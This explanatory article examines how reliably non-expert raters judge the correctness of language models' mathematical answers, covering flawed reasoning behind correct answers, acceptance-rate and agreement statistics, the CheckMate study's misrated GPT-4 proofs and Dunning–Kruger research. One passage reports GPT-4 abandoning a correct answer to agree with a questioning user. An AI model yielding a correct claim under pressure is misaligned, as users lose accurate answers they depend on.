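# The reliability of human ratings of mathematical correctness when raters lack expertise in the problem

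## Correctness, expertise and the errors a rater can make

Large language models answer mathematical problems that range from school exercises to open research questions. Software can check an answer when it is a single number and the correct number is on file. A person often has to judge whether a proof or an explanation is correct, and that person may not have been able to solve the problem alone. A *non-expert rater* is someone who judges an answer to a problem they could not reliably solve.

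People rate model mathematics for several purposes, including grading benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. FrontierMath consists of expert-level problems with short numeric or symbolic answers that a program can check. First Proof, a set of research-level questions, requires full proofs, which cannot be graded automatically, and the mathematicians who wrote the questions graded the answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) treats their verdicts as authoritative in a way that automatic grades cannot be.

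Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first collect human judgements of a model's outputs, often by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the rater prefers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong proof, the reward model will learn to score such proofs highly, and training will tend to make them more common. For mathematics, developers can instead use a program that compares the model's final answer with a stored one and rewards a match, so no person has to judge each answer.

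On public comparison sites, visitors type in a question, read two answers and pick the better one. This *preference vote* does not record whether either answer is correct, although readers may take the resulting rankings as a measure of mathematical skill. Ordinary users also judge the help they receive, usually without an answer key, and the CheckMate study collected judgements of this kind.

### A correct answer and a correct argument

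Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is invalid because it would also turn 26/63 into 2/3, when the true value is about 0.41. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate one of six ways in which a language model can reach a correct final answer through invalid steps. In another, the model tests a rule on a few cases and declares it proved for all cases.

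In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted such cases under repeated sampling, where a model attempts each problem many times. Their main models were Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, all from 2024. In one experiment, a model wrote 256 solutions to each of 90 problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. For each problem, a scoring model picked the solution it rated highest, and a program checked the final number. Human annotators then checked the solutions with correct final numbers for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts.

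For one small Qwen model, 16.0% of the solutions with a correct final answer had flawed reasoning. The share was 25.9% for a model of the same size whose training had rewarded final answers alone. These are about 4 of 25 and 7 of 27 solutions, so the difference could easily be chance. As the number of attempts rose, the models generally got more final answers right and more solutions fully right, but a gap between the two counts remained. For the largest Qwen model, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder problem sets.

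A right answer can come with almost no argument. Wang and colleagues reproduce a solution by Llama 3.1 70B to a counting problem about pairs of subsets. Most of its seven headed steps name a calculation ("derive a formula", "simplify the formula") without carrying it out, yet the final answer, 245, is correct. In another example, a Qwen model evaluates a sum as about 3.318 when it is about 3.847. The question asked only for the whole-number part, so the final answer was still correct.

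Other studies report very different rates, and part of the reason seems to be how strictly people read. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined solutions to competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025. Only 49.6% of the 117 solutions with a correct final answer had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found reasoning errors in only 2 of 69 correct answers from a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The two studies used different problems and different standards. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from what came before. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to overlook minor errors that left the final answer unchanged, and for this model they read only the final write-up, which often left out too much detail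 to check.

Stronger models make these errors too. On 32 questions, Mang and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers and 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27. They chose these questions because a much weaker model had reached the right answer to each one only through unsound reasoning, so the figures are not estimates of the general rate. Both models date from 2025.

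### True and false acceptance

Researchers score a rater by comparing the rater's verdicts with reference verdicts, called *reference labels*. A reference label may come from a known answer, an expert panel or a formal proof check, in which a program verifies a proof written in a specialised logical language. The comparison gives two numbers: the *true acceptance rate*, t, which is the share of correct answers that the rater calls correct, and the *false acceptance rate*, f, which is the share of incorrect answers that the rater calls correct. A perfect rater has t = 100% and f = 0%.

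Suppose a model has written 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are incorrect according to the reference labels. Rater A calls every answer correct. Rater B reads the answers but calls some correct ones incorrect and some incorrect ones correct.

| | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Incorrect answers accepted (of 20) | t | f | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
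| Rater B | 64 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Both raters give the right verdict on 80 answers out of 100, but only B's verdicts help tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An unrated answer from this batch has an 80% chance of being correct. That chance is still 80% if A accepts the answer, but rises to 64 in 68, or about 94%, if B does. B's rejections are less useful, since 16 of the 32 answers B rejects are correct.

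Overall accuracy hides the difference because it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the rater. If p is the share of answers that are correct, then

accuracy = p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

When half the answers are correct (p = 50%), A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 80%. When p is 95%, A scores 95% and B still scores 80%, so A looks better despite accepting every answer. This problem grows as models improve, because a strong model's answers may contain few errors, and a study that reports only accuracy would then overrate the raters who accept answers most readily. Reporting t − f, the rate of accepting correct answers minus the rate of accepting incorrect ones, guards against this because it is zero for A and 60 percentage points for B at any value of p.

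Wang and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of solutions with flawed reasoning among those with a correct final answer. This differs from the rate f, which describes a rater rather than the model's solutions and has incorrect answers as its denominator.

The value of f also depends on what "correct" means. In Guo and colleagues' data, models got the right answer on 117 of 146 problems with a definite final answer, and 58 of those 117 solutions had sound reasoning. A rater who accepted every solution with the right final answer and rejected the rest would make no errors against the answer key, but would accept 59 of the 88 solutions whose reasoning experts labeled unsound, an f of 67%.

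Expert labels also involve choices. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a comparison of human and automatic grading on university-level proofs, describes an expert who gave half marks to proofs that omitted the necessary assumption that the graph is connected. The automatic graders did not penalise the omission properly. Half marks are a reasonable grade, but t and f require each proof to be labelled correct or incorrect, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether a rater who accepted such a proof made an error.

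### What counts as expertise

Expertise is relative to the problem. A number theorist may be a non-expert rater of a proof in algebraic topology, and a good secondary-school student is expert enough to mark quadratic equations. Mang and colleagues used annotators chosen for their skill, but still discarded four problems from their analysis because these were beyond the annotators' abilities or because the annotators were unsure how to understand the solution. A rater who has to enter a verdict before moving to the next item cannot set such problems aside.

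Testing whether each rater could solve each problem would take a long time, so researchers usually record something easier to check, and the easiest is a degree. Guo and colleagues, for instance, used mathematics graduate students with long experience of competitions. A degree is evidence of training across a broad field, but it is weaker evidence that a rater can solve any one problem in it. Probably for this reason, the annotators also had official solutions, and each annotation went through three rounds of review, each by a different expert.

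A screening test is closer to the actual work. Candidates solve sample problems, or grade answers for which the employer already has reference labels, and those who do well enough may start rating. The result is an average over the test items, and it predicts performance on the real task only as far as the real problems resemble the sample in topic and difficulty. For example, a rater who passed a test on calculus may later have to rate combinatorics problems.

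*Self-rated confidence* is how sure a rater says they are, before seeing any answer, that they could solve the problem alone. It has the advantage of being specific to a single problem, and it takes only a few seconds to collect, but raters can misjudge their own ability. It also differs from *verdict confidence*, which is how sure a rater says they are that their judgement of an answer is right. A rater might doubt that they could find a proof and still feel certain that the proof they are shown is correct.

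The most direct evidence of a rater's expertise in a problem is that they have already solved it correctly. This is hard to arrange, and for research questions it may leave only a handful of eligible people. The First Proof graders, who judged answers to their own questions, probably come close to this standard. Reference solutions are a partial substitute. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a model grading without reference material scored weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too high, on a scale that runs to 7, and links this error to the model's own difficulty in solving the tasks. That result concerns automatic graders, and extending it to people would require separate evidence.

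### Agreement between raters

Reference labels are costly too, and many projects simply ask several people to rate the same answer and check whether they concur. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a line. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each rater says "correct", then

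kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers. They both accept 83, both reject 3 and disagree on the other 14, so P is 0.86. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes C equal to 0.82. Kappa is then 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. It is low despite the 86% agreement because both raters accept most answers, so they would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated.

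Researchers can also calculate kappa between a rater and the reference labels, and it then depends on the rater's accuracy. Rater A from the table would get 0 and rater B about 0.49, although both are right 80% of the time. Kappa between two raters, however, doesn't use the reference labels. If both raters judge answers by how tidy the layout is, they may accept the same wrong answers, reject the same correct ones and still have a kappa of 1.

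## The CheckMate study and the wrong answers its participants accepted

In April 2023, researchers led from the University of Cambridge asked people with a mathematical background to prove theorems with a language model's help and then rate all of the model's responses. Some participants who doubted they could prove the theorem alone gave wrong responses full marks for correctness. Collins, Jiang and colleagues first reported this in a preprint, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2024). They built a web platform called CheckMate for the study and used it to collect MathConverse, a set of conversations and ratings.

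### How the study worked

The participants were unpaid volunteers. Collins and colleagues sent a link to the survey to the mailing list of Cambridge's mathematics department, to a forum for users of the formal proof language Lean, and to mathematical friends at other universities. They also invited some machine learning students who had studied mathematics. Participants ranged from undergraduates to professors. The survey was open from 7 to 24 April and received 25 entries. For privacy reasons, the researchers stored no identifying information, so they cannot confirm that the 25 entries came from 25 different people.

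Each participant chose one of six undergraduate topics, such as number theory or linear algebra. The nine problems for each topic came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. Some were famous theorems and others were obscure exercises. Participants could have up to 20 exchanges per problem with one of three OpenAI models: InstructGPT, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or the then-new GPT-4. They worked on a different problem with each model and did not know which model they were talking to.

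Some participants gave the model the whole problem, while others asked for a definition or for help with a single step. An entry covered 3.1 problems on average, and a participant sent a model 3.4 queries on average, which works out to roughly 78 conversations. The 261 rated responses in these conversations include definitions and short clarifications as well as attempted proofs.

Before each conversation, the participant said how confident they were of solving the problem "entirely on your own". Afterwards they went back through the conversation and rated each response for correctness and for helpfulness. The confidence and correctness scales had these labels:

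| Score | Confidence in solving the problem | Correctness of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Definitely could not solve on my own | N/A: this response does not contain any mathematical information |
| 1 | Very unlikely to be able to solve on my own | Completely incorrect or nonsensical |
| 2 | Unlikely to be able to solve on my own | Multiple critical maths errors |
| 3 | May be able to solve on my own | At least one critical math error or multiple small errors |
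| 4 | Likely be able to solve on my own | One or more minor errors, but otherwise mostly correct |
| 5 | Very likely to be able to solve on my own | One or two minor errors, but almost entirely correct |
| 6 | Definitely can solve on my own | Completely correct |

Only a 6 on the correctness scale means the participant saw no errors. A response with one small slip could reasonably get a 4 or a 5, since those labels overlap, but a response with a critical error should get 3 at most. The helpfulness scale ran from 0, "actively harmful", to 6, "definitely helpful". Participants who already knew how to solve the problem had to imagine how helpful the response would be to an undergraduate seeing the problem for the first time.

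### Wrong responses with full marks

Collins and colleagues found cases where a participant with a confidence of 3 or less gave a 6 to a response that contained a mistake. William Hart, a number theorist and co-author, commented on the mistakes in three of these cases.

In one response the model gave the degree of a polynomial g(x) as n. Hart points out that the degree is clearly n + 1. He adds that the model's next statement is also wrong, because a polynomial of degree n cannot be identically zero, and that he could not follow its argument that g and another polynomial, f, should be identical. The problem was probably to show that a polynomial of degree n has at most n roots, which at least one participant discussed with a model. A standard proof starts from the assumption that f has degree n but n + 1 different roots, and defines g as the product of the factors (x − r), one for each root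 r, so g has degree n + 1. But g would also have to divide f, which is impossible because f is not zero and has a lower degree. If this was the problem, giving g degree n removes the contradiction the proof depends on.

Another response contained a false claim that certain terms in a sum were divisible by 4. Hart's comment is that this is obvious only for the terms with i > 1, so the response is incorrect unless n is even. His comment fits one of the study's number theory problems, which was to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in integers when n and m are both greater than 1. The model's argument can be reconstructed on that assumption. Since 2ᵐ is even, aⁿ must be odd, and so must a. Write a as 2k + 1 and expand:

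aⁿ = (2k + 1)ⁿ = 1 + 2kn + (terms containing (2k)² or a higher power of 2k).

The terms in the bracket are all divisible by 4. If 2kn were also always divisible by 4, then aⁿ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 1 + aⁿ would leave a remainder of 2. But 2ᵐ is divisible by 4 whenever m is greater than 1, so the two sides could never be equal and the theorem would follow.

This argument works when n is even, but it fails when a = 3 and n = 3, where k = 1. The expansion is 27 = 1 + 6 + 12 + 8, and 6 is not divisible by 4. The left side of the original equation is 1 + 27 = 28, which is divisible by 4, so there is no contradiction. The theorem is still true in this case, because 28 = 4 × 7 is not a power of 2. But proving it for all odd n takes a further idea, which is that for a > 1, the number 1 + aⁿ is a + 1 times an odd whole number greater than 1. On this reconstruction, the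 participant gave full marks to a proof that omits the case of odd n.

Hart saw a different mistake when he gave this problem to GPT-4 himself. GPT-4 expanded aⁿ correctly and wrote the terms in the bracket as 4s. It then claimed that

1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ.

The left side of this equation is aⁿ, but it should be 1 + aⁿ, so the correct line is 2 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ. Hart calls this "a beguiling step that a human might overlook as correct". Without the 1, the left side is odd and the right side is even, so the equation is impossible for every n and there seems to be nothing left to prove. Both sides of the correct equation are even, so that argument fails. When Hart asked GPT-4 to correct itself, it did not find the mistake, and his repeated requests for a new proof produced other algebraic errors. His remark about human readers is an expert's guess, because he did not test whether anyone would miss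 the step.

The mistake in the third case is simpler. The model claimed that a matrix was equal to its transpose, the matrix obtained by turning its rows into columns. Hart replies that this is not necessarily so, and that the rest of the response is poorly explained. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) is a counterexample, because its transpose has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Almost any small random matrix would have exposed the error, so this participant probably did not try an example.

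Collins and colleagues give one more case in the June 2023 version of the preprint. The problem was to prove that every n × n matrix A has a minimal polynomial of degree at most n². The minimal polynomial is the polynomial of lowest degree, with leading coefficient 1, that gives zero when A is substituted for x. The response started from a polynomial p with p(A) = 0, then took the non-zero polynomial of least degree that divides p and called it the minimal polynomial. Collins and colleagues explain that this polynomial need not give zero at A.

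Suppose A has 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then p(x) = (x − 2)(x − 3) gives p(A) = 0. The factor x − 2 divides p and has a lower degree, but substituting A gives A − 2I, which is not zero because it has a 1 on its diagonal. The response should have required that the divisor also give zero at A. A generous reader might add this requirement without noticing that it was missing, and Collins and colleagues say that people often make the same mistake in their own proofs. We cannot tell from a rating of 6 whether the participant missed the gap or filled it in.

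Participants did catch mistakes in other responses. One asked GPT-4 how to show that a linear transformation and its transpose have the same rank, which is the dimension of the column space. GPT-4 claimed that the two have the same column space, but only the dimensions have to match. For example, the column space of the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) consists of the multiples of (1, 0), while that of its transpose consists of the multiples of (0, 1). The participant gave this response a 2 for correctness.

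GPT-4 also made errors that almost anyone could see. Another co-author, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, asked it for a set of at least six primes in which the smallest prime equals the number of primes in the set. GPT-4 gave 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, wrote that there were six primes and that the smallest was 7, and concluded that the set met the condition. In another test it wrote that the integral of x² − 1/3 from −1 to 1 is zero because the function is odd, meaning that its value changes sign when x does. The function is not odd, since it equals 2/3 at both 1 and −1. How often a rater accepts wrong answers will depend heavily on whether those answers contain mistakes like these or mistakes like the missing 1.

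### What participants said about checking

About a month after the survey, the researchers asked some of the more experienced participants how they had handled responses they weren't sure were correct. They print four replies. One participant admitted being "often too lazy to check the model's lengthy response". Another compared the work to grading homework, which is easy when the answers are all right or all wrong and harder when valid arguments are mixed with mistakes. This participant also found long responses difficult to check, especially if the mistake came near the beginning.

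The participant who mentioned laziness also described nearly accepting a false statement. The problem, probably Hurwitz's theorem, was about approximating numbers by fractions. The model suggested using continued fractions, a standard way of producing good approximations. The usual bound on the error of such an approximation p/q is 1/q², but Hurwitz's theorem requires an error below 1/(√5 q²), which is less than half as large. The participant asked if a closer estimate existed, and the model supplied one. The participant realised that this estimate was false only when reviewing the whole exchange at the end. Because CheckMate asked for ratings after the conversation rather than after each response, participants had a second chance to notice errors.

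One participant looked up facts and proofs outside the conversation, reasoning that a scientific study should not depend on their own mistaken assertions. Another recommended using the response as a hint and then searching textbooks and published papers, or asking the model the same question from several angles. Repeated questioning is unreliable because the model may change a correct answer. Wenda Li, a co-author who works on formal mathematics, asked GPT-4 if it was sure that (√2 − 2)², which is about 0.34, was greater than zero. GPT-4 apologised for its earlier, correct statement and said that the value was zero. It changed its answer again only when Li questioned this too.

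When rating answers for MathConverse, some participants worked through the argument, some consulted other sources and at least one sometimes did neither. Collins and colleagues warn about "lazy checking" and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an output because a machine produced it, but they did not measure the effect of either. The replies do not show which participants gave the mistaken 6s.

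### Two theorems with mistakes in them

After the survey started, someone told the researchers that two of the problems were misstated. The researchers left both in to see whether participants or models would detect the errors.

One was Hurwitz's theorem, which says that for any irrational number ξ there are infinitely many fractions p/q in lowest terms that differ from ξ by less than 1/(√5 q²). Because of a copying error, the survey version required p and q to be positive, which makes the statement false for negative ξ. If ξ = −√2, every positive fraction is more than 1.41 away from it, but the permitted error is at most 1/√5, or about 0.45, so no such fractions exist.

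The other was a puzzle called Tamref's Last Theorem, according to which the only integer solutions of nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ have the form 2ˣ + 2ˣ = 2ˣ⁺¹. ProofWiki had left the word "non-trivial" out of the statement, which is false without it because n = 0 is also a solution when the exponents are positive.

The researchers found no significant difference in how participants behaved on these two problems. They attribute this to experienced mathematicians remembering the correct theorem, or easily guessing what it was meant to say, and correcting the statement mentally. Some typed only a theorem's name into the chat, so the model never received the mistake. GPT-4 did better than its users on the second problem, where its responses either mentioned n = 0 or specified non-trivial solutions. On Hurwitz's theorem, all three models accepted the false condition when participants supplied it, and none found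 a good solution.

This was a weak test of attention, because a participant who silently corrects a statement looks the same in the data as one who never notices the error. It does illustrate how an expert's knowledge can interfere with literal reading. It also makes it harder to assign reference labels to these responses. No proof of the misstated Hurwitz theorem can be correct, but a proof of the real theorem might deserve a 6 from a participant who assumed that was the question.

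### Correctness and helpfulness

After removing responses with no mathematical content, Collins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between ratings of correctness and helpfulness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They conclude that a model needs to be mostly correct to be a useful assistant.

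That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation supports it less strongly than it appears to, because the same person gave both ratings to each response. Someone who mistakes a wrong proof for a right one will probably also rate it as helpful, which raises the correlation. The 0.83 therefore measures how closely helpfulness ratings track what participants *believed* about correctness. An independent grader would have to assess the responses to establish how closely those ratings track actual correctness.

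Ratings for correctness and helpfulness sometimes differed. The participant who gave GPT-4's rank argument a 2 for correctness gave it a 4 for helpfulness. The argument contained serious errors, but it had the outline of a correct proof and cited a relevant theorem. Other responses got a 6 for correctness but only a 3 for helpfulness, for instance because they were too wordy. Separate questions let participants record these differences, which a preference vote would not show.

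Participants tended to end a conversation when they rated the latest response above 4 on both scales or below 2 on both. This suggests that false acceptance can also keep an error from being corrected, because a reader convinced by a wrong proof will probably stop asking the model questions.

### How far the evidence goes

The printed cases show that people with mathematical training sometimes give full marks to wrong answers when they are unsure that they could solve the problem themselves. Collins and colleagues do not report how often this happened or compare participants with low and high confidence. They acknowledge that participants who could not already solve a problem "may be falsely judging the correctness" of a response, and they suggest sending the conversations to outside evaluators as a next step.

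Counting only scores of 6 could also understate the number of serious misjudgements. A participant who gave a 5 to a proof with a critical error misjudged it badly, but would not appear among the reported instances.

The University of Cambridge said in its news release, *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots*, that participants who were less confident in their own abilities were "more likely" to rate incorrect responses as correct. The published paper reports only that this sometimes happened, and Collins (2023) said the same in a talk on the study. The university's claim may be true, but supporting it requires comparing the rates at which more and less confident participants accepted wrong responses. Suppose that participants saw 100 wrong responses and accepted ten, and that the less confident participants accepted seven of those ten. If they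 had also seen 70 of the 100, then they accepted 10% of the wrong responses they saw, and so did everyone else. An imbalance like this is quite likely, because people tend to be less confident about hard problems and models tend to make more mistakes on them.

"Low confidence" is also a broad category in this study, covering four of the seven points on the scale, including 3, which means "may be able to solve on my own". A participant who chose 3 might have had a good chance of finding a proof, and the researchers do not give the exact confidence score for each printed case. Participants gave their scores before the conversation started, and might have understood the problem much better after several exchanges.

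None of the participants were lay people in the ordinary sense. Even those without a mathematics degree had probably encountered some university mathematics. CheckMate provides no evidence on whether members of the public would accept more wrong proofs than these participants did, or would distrust any proof they could not follow and reject more of the correct ones.

The study is also limited by its models, all three of which are now several generations old. Hart thought that school algebra, rather than the depth of the mathematics, often held GPT-4 back. The study can't show how often current models make mistakes of this kind, or whether people find their mistakes easier or harder to spot.

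The existing data could fill some of these gaps. The project's public GitHub repository, collinskatie's *CheckMate*, contains the queries and responses with the ratings for each one. It also records each participant's confidence, mathematical background and time spent, although some confidence scores are missing. No published study appears to have regraded all the responses.

One could count how many responses received a 6 at each level of confidence without regrading them, but this acceptance rate includes both correct and wrong responses. In the notation used earlier, it equals p × t + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of responses that are correct. Less confident participants might give fewer 6s because they chose harder problems and saw worse responses, even if they were also easier to fool.

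If experts labelled every response as correct or incorrect without seeing the original ratings, one could calculate t and f separately for each level of confidence. The experts would first have to decide how to treat incomplete proofs, definitions and the two misstated theorems. It would also make sense to report attempted proofs separately, since looking up a definition is much easier than checking a proof. The labels would also make the average scores by topic easier to interpret. Participants gave GPT-4 an average of 5.65 for correctness in linear algebra and 3.15 in number theory, but at least two of the mistaken 6s were for responses about matrices, and the averages don't show how much of the gap comes from better answers and how much from more lenient marking.

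Even then the estimates would be rough. Participants gave one confidence score per conversation, so there are at most about 78 scores for the 261 responses. The 54 problems had fewer than two conversations each on average, so there are few chances to compare confident and unconfident people on the same theorem. If regrading found 100 wrong responses, half of them seen by less confident participants, and these participants accepted 10 of their 50 while the others accepted 5, the false acceptance rates would be 20% and 10%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. The estimates are even less certain because several responses often come from the same conversation.

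## What self-rated confidence says about a rater

Some CheckMate participants who doubted that they could prove a theorem gave full marks to wrong responses about it. They may have been unable to check the responses, although their doubts may have been a poor guide to their ability. Inability to check would not by itself explain the full marks, because a person who cannot check an answer does not have to accept it.

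### Confidence, ability and certainty about a verdict

Self-rated confidence, actual ability to solve a problem and verdict confidence often rise and fall together, but any two of them can come apart.

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) found a wide gap between confidence and ability. In one experiment, 140 Cornell undergraduates attempted ten logic puzzles known as Wason selection tasks. A typical puzzle shows four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. On average, the 37 lowest scorers thought they had solved 5.5 puzzles but had solved 0.3. They made this estimate after working through the puzzles, so they had more information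 than a rater who only glances at a problem before guessing.

Able people can also be less confident than their ability warrants. LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy* describes a study by the psychologist Frank Pajares in which gifted girls in eighth grade outperformed gifted boys in mathematics but were no more confident.

A good mathematician who reads too fast can have high verdict confidence and still be wrong. Someone who could easily prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions might skim past the missing 1 in GPT-4's version of the equation and feel certain that the proof is right. Self-rated confidence can also differ from verdict confidence when an answer uses an unfamiliar method. A student may be rightly sure that she can evaluate an integral by substitution, but have no idea whether the model's answer is correct if it uses complex analysis, which she has never studied.

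### From low confidence to false acceptance

The claim that raters with low self-rated confidence accept more wrong answers depends on three premises:

1. Raters with low confidence are, on average, less able to solve the problem.
2. Raters who are less able to solve a problem are worse at telling correct answers to it from wrong ones.
3. A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct will accept it, rather than reject it or decline to judge.

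All three premises sound reasonable, but each has a plausible alternative. First, confidence might reflect modesty or familiarity more than ability, and the least able raters might know too little about the subject to doubt themselves. Many of the worst verdicts would then come from confident raters. Second, unsure raters might read more slowly, try examples and look things up, while confident raters trust their first impressions. The unsure raters' extra effort could make up for some of the ability they lack. Third, unsure raters might be suspicious of anything they cannot follow, and would then reject many correct answers and accept few wrong ones.

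### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept

A rater with a high false acceptance rate may be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones, or may be able to tell to some extent but accept anything that is not plainly wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of correctness, which can be represented as a number. For wrong answers, these numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For correct answers, the curve has the same shape but a higher mean, called d′ (read "d-prime"). The rater accepts every answer whose number is above some threshold. If d′ is large, the curves barely overlap, and the rater can accept few wrong answers while rejecting few correct ones. If d′ is 0, the curves are identical and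 the rater is guessing.

Both quantities follow from t and f, the shares of correct and wrong answers that the rater accepts. Let z(p) be the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Then

d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(t) + z(f)]

where c gives the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies halfway between the centres of the two curves, negative for a lenient rater and positive for a strict one.

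Suppose raters C and D both accept 90% of correct answers, but C accepts 70% of wrong answers and D accepts 20%. Since z(0.9) is 1.28, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.2) is −0.84, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 for C and 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 for D.

| | t | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater C | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Rater D | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

C is more lenient than D, but being stricter would not be enough to fix C's ratings. If C raised the threshold until f fell to 20%, t would drop to about 47%, so C would reject more than half of the correct answers. If D became lenient enough to reach an f of 70%, D would accept 99.6% of correct answers. We can therefore infer little about a rater's discrimination from an f of 70% unless we also know t.

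The premises about ability and checking predict that unsure raters have a low d′, but not that they have a high f. A rater with a d′ of 0 accepts the same share of correct and wrong answers. That share can be anything from none to all, depending only on the rater's threshold, which is the subject of the third premise.

A rater's d′ also depends on how plausible the wrong answers in the test are. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a language model judged wrong answers it had not written. Its average stated confidence was 0.31 for the most plausible ones, 0.12 for easier ones and 0.06 for answers unrelated to the question. People probably show a similar pattern, so comparing two groups of raters is fair only if both see equally plausible wrong answers.

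### How well confidence predicts success

In school mathematics, more confident students tend to perform better. The OECD's *How confident are students in their ability to solve mathematics problems?* links students' belief that they can solve mathematics problems to a 49-point difference in mathematics scores, which it equates to a year of school. Confidence was also strongly associated with having met similar problems in class. Among students with similar performance and socio-economic status, those whose parents expected them to go to university were generally more confident. Two equally able raters could therefore report quite different levels of confidence.

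Pajares and Miller (1995) compared students' confidence in solving particular problems, in performing mathematics-related tasks and in succeeding in mathematics-related courses. Confidence in solving the particular problems best predicted how well students later did on them. This favours CheckMate's approach of asking participants about each problem before the conversation, rather than asking them once how good they are at mathematics.

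Even specific estimates can be rough. Kruger and Dunning asked students how many questions they had answered correctly, and the estimates correlated with actual scores at 0.50 on the Wason puzzles and 0.54 on a grammar test. On a third test, of logical reasoning, none of the students' three self-assessments correlated with their scores to a statistically significant degree. A correlation of 0.5 is useful for comparing large groups, but ranking individuals by their estimates would misplace many of them.

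Kruger and Dunning think people overestimate themselves only in subjects where they know enough to believe they can produce correct answers. Hardly anyone who knows no Slovenian thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs. Similarly, someone who has never heard of a minimal polynomial will probably admit that they cannot prove a theorem about one. A student halfway through a linear algebra course may be more likely to overestimate their ability, because the notation looks familiar and the theorem sounds like something from the lectures. If so, self-rated confidence will identify complete outsiders fairly well but miss many people with partial knowledge.

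### The Dunning–Kruger effect and its critics

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of poor performers to overestimate themselves. Kruger and Dunning argue that this happens because people who lack the skill to answer correctly also lack the skill to recognise that their answers are wrong. If they are right, this supports the premise that people who are weak at solving problems are also weak at checking solutions.

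Critics reply that the same pattern can arise without differences in self-knowledge. Suppose every student in a class knows nothing about their own rank and guesses the 65th percentile. Students in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, overestimate themselves by 53 points. Those in the top quarter, who average about the 88th, underestimate themselves by 23. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated. Kruger and Dunning answered that regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the poorest performers in their studies were nearly four times as far off as the best. But the errors also become lopsided when people generally rate themselves above average, as in the example.

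The ends of the scale cause another distortion. For example, someone who scores close to zero has almost no room to underestimate that score. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its account of the effect on this distortion.

How much people overestimate their scores also depends on how many mistakes they make, as the research-methods blog Replication Index points out. Suppose two students each fail to notice half of their own mistakes on a 20-question test. The one who makes ten mistakes overestimates her score by five, and the one who makes two overestimates hers by one. Both have the same false acceptance rate for their own answers, so the larger overestimate isn't evidence of worse checking.

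*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) removed one source of regression to the mean by measuring skill on different trials from the ones on which people estimated their performance. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.53 for estimates of rank and −0.42 for estimates of score. In a further analysis, this pattern came almost entirely from the performance scores, and self-knowledge contributed negligibly or slightly in the opposite direction.

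Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested whether less intelligent people misjudge their own intelligence by more, and found errors of equal size across the whole range. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this result probably came from how they recoded people's self-assessments. This dispute, which is still open, is about how people estimate their own scores or abilities. Kruger and Dunning also ran two experiments that are more relevant to raters, because participants judged individual tests or answers.

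### Weak performers as graders

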